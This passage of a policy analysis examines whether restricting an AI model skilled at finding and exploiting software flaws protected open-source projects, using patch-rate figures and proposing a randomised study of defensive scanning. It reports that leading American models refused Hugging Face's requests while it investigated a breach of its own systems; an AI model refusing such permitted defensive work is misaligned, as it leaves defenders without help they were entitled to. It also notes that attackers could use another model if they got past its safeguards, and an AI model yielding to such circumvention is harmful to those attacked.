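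Mozilla repaired flaws in Firefox quickly without using a restricted model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Of these, 14 were of high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. By 6 March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos, Mozilla had shipped fixes for most of the reported problems. Anthropic had sent small test cases and suggested repairs with its reports, and Mozilla had staff ready to deal with them.

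Open-weight models help defenders too. Axios reports that Z.ai claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a breach of its own systems, the leading American models refused its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. Safeguards can therefore slow a defender who lacks vetted access, even during an emergency.

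### Whether the delay was long enough

About seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking networks. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. For the lag to protect the open-source projects on Anthropic's list, maintainers would have had to fix most of the reported flaws within that time.

According to the ledger, maintainers did not fix flaws as fast as they were reported. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by late May. Even if all 217 fixes recorded by November were for those flaws, 86% of them would still have had no recorded fix more than five months later, although some of the reports may have been duplicates or mistakes. The ledger records about 31 fixes a month across the whole period. Clearing all the flaws reported by November would have required about 730 a month for seven months.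 Even if nine fixes went unrecorded for every one in the ledger, more than half of the flaws would still be open.

The delay was more useful to organisations that could act on it. Microsoft and Mozilla have security staff, control their own releases and can deliver updates to most users automatically. For a small project with a few volunteers, seven months of private warning may only lengthen the list of unrepaired flaws. In the PHP case, the developers had known about one of the flaws since 2024, which shows that even years of warning may not be enough. A working exploit might have persuaded them to fix it sooner. Mythos is unusually good at building exploits, so it could help maintainers decide which of several thousand reports to deal with first.

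The restriction did not account for all of this time, because Moonshot would have needed months to build an equally good open-weight model even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April. The restriction prevented attackers from using Mythos itself during those months, but by late April they could try GPT-5.5 instead, if they could get past its safeguards.

### Why attack counts cannot isolate one model

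Even a perfect record of attacks would not be enough to measure the effect of Mythos or any substitute for it. Several strong models came out within a few months, and attackers seldom reveal which one they use. Attack counts also combine the effects of better attacks and better defence. If attackers make twice as many attempts while repairs halve each attempt's chance of success, the number of successful attacks stays the same.

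Ordinary variation can also hide small effects. At the 2025 average of 8 zero-days a month, the expected total for eight months is 64, and chance alone would often move that total up or down by about 8. A model that gave attackers one extra zero-day a month would also add 8, so its effect would be indistinguishable from chance.

Better evidence about attackers would have to come from their own files, as in the OALABS and Dream cases, or from developers' logs. Those logs cover only closed models, so the more attackers move to open-weight models, the less of their activity will be visible.

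The effect on defence would be easier to measure. Anthropic could admit projects to its scanning service in random order, and researchers could then compare the share of flaws that attackers exploited in projects that joined early and late. If early scanning halved that share from 1.4% to 0.7%, researchers would need about 3,300 flaws in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if flaws in the same project tend to be attacked together. Anthropic's ledger already lists more than 7,000 flaws.
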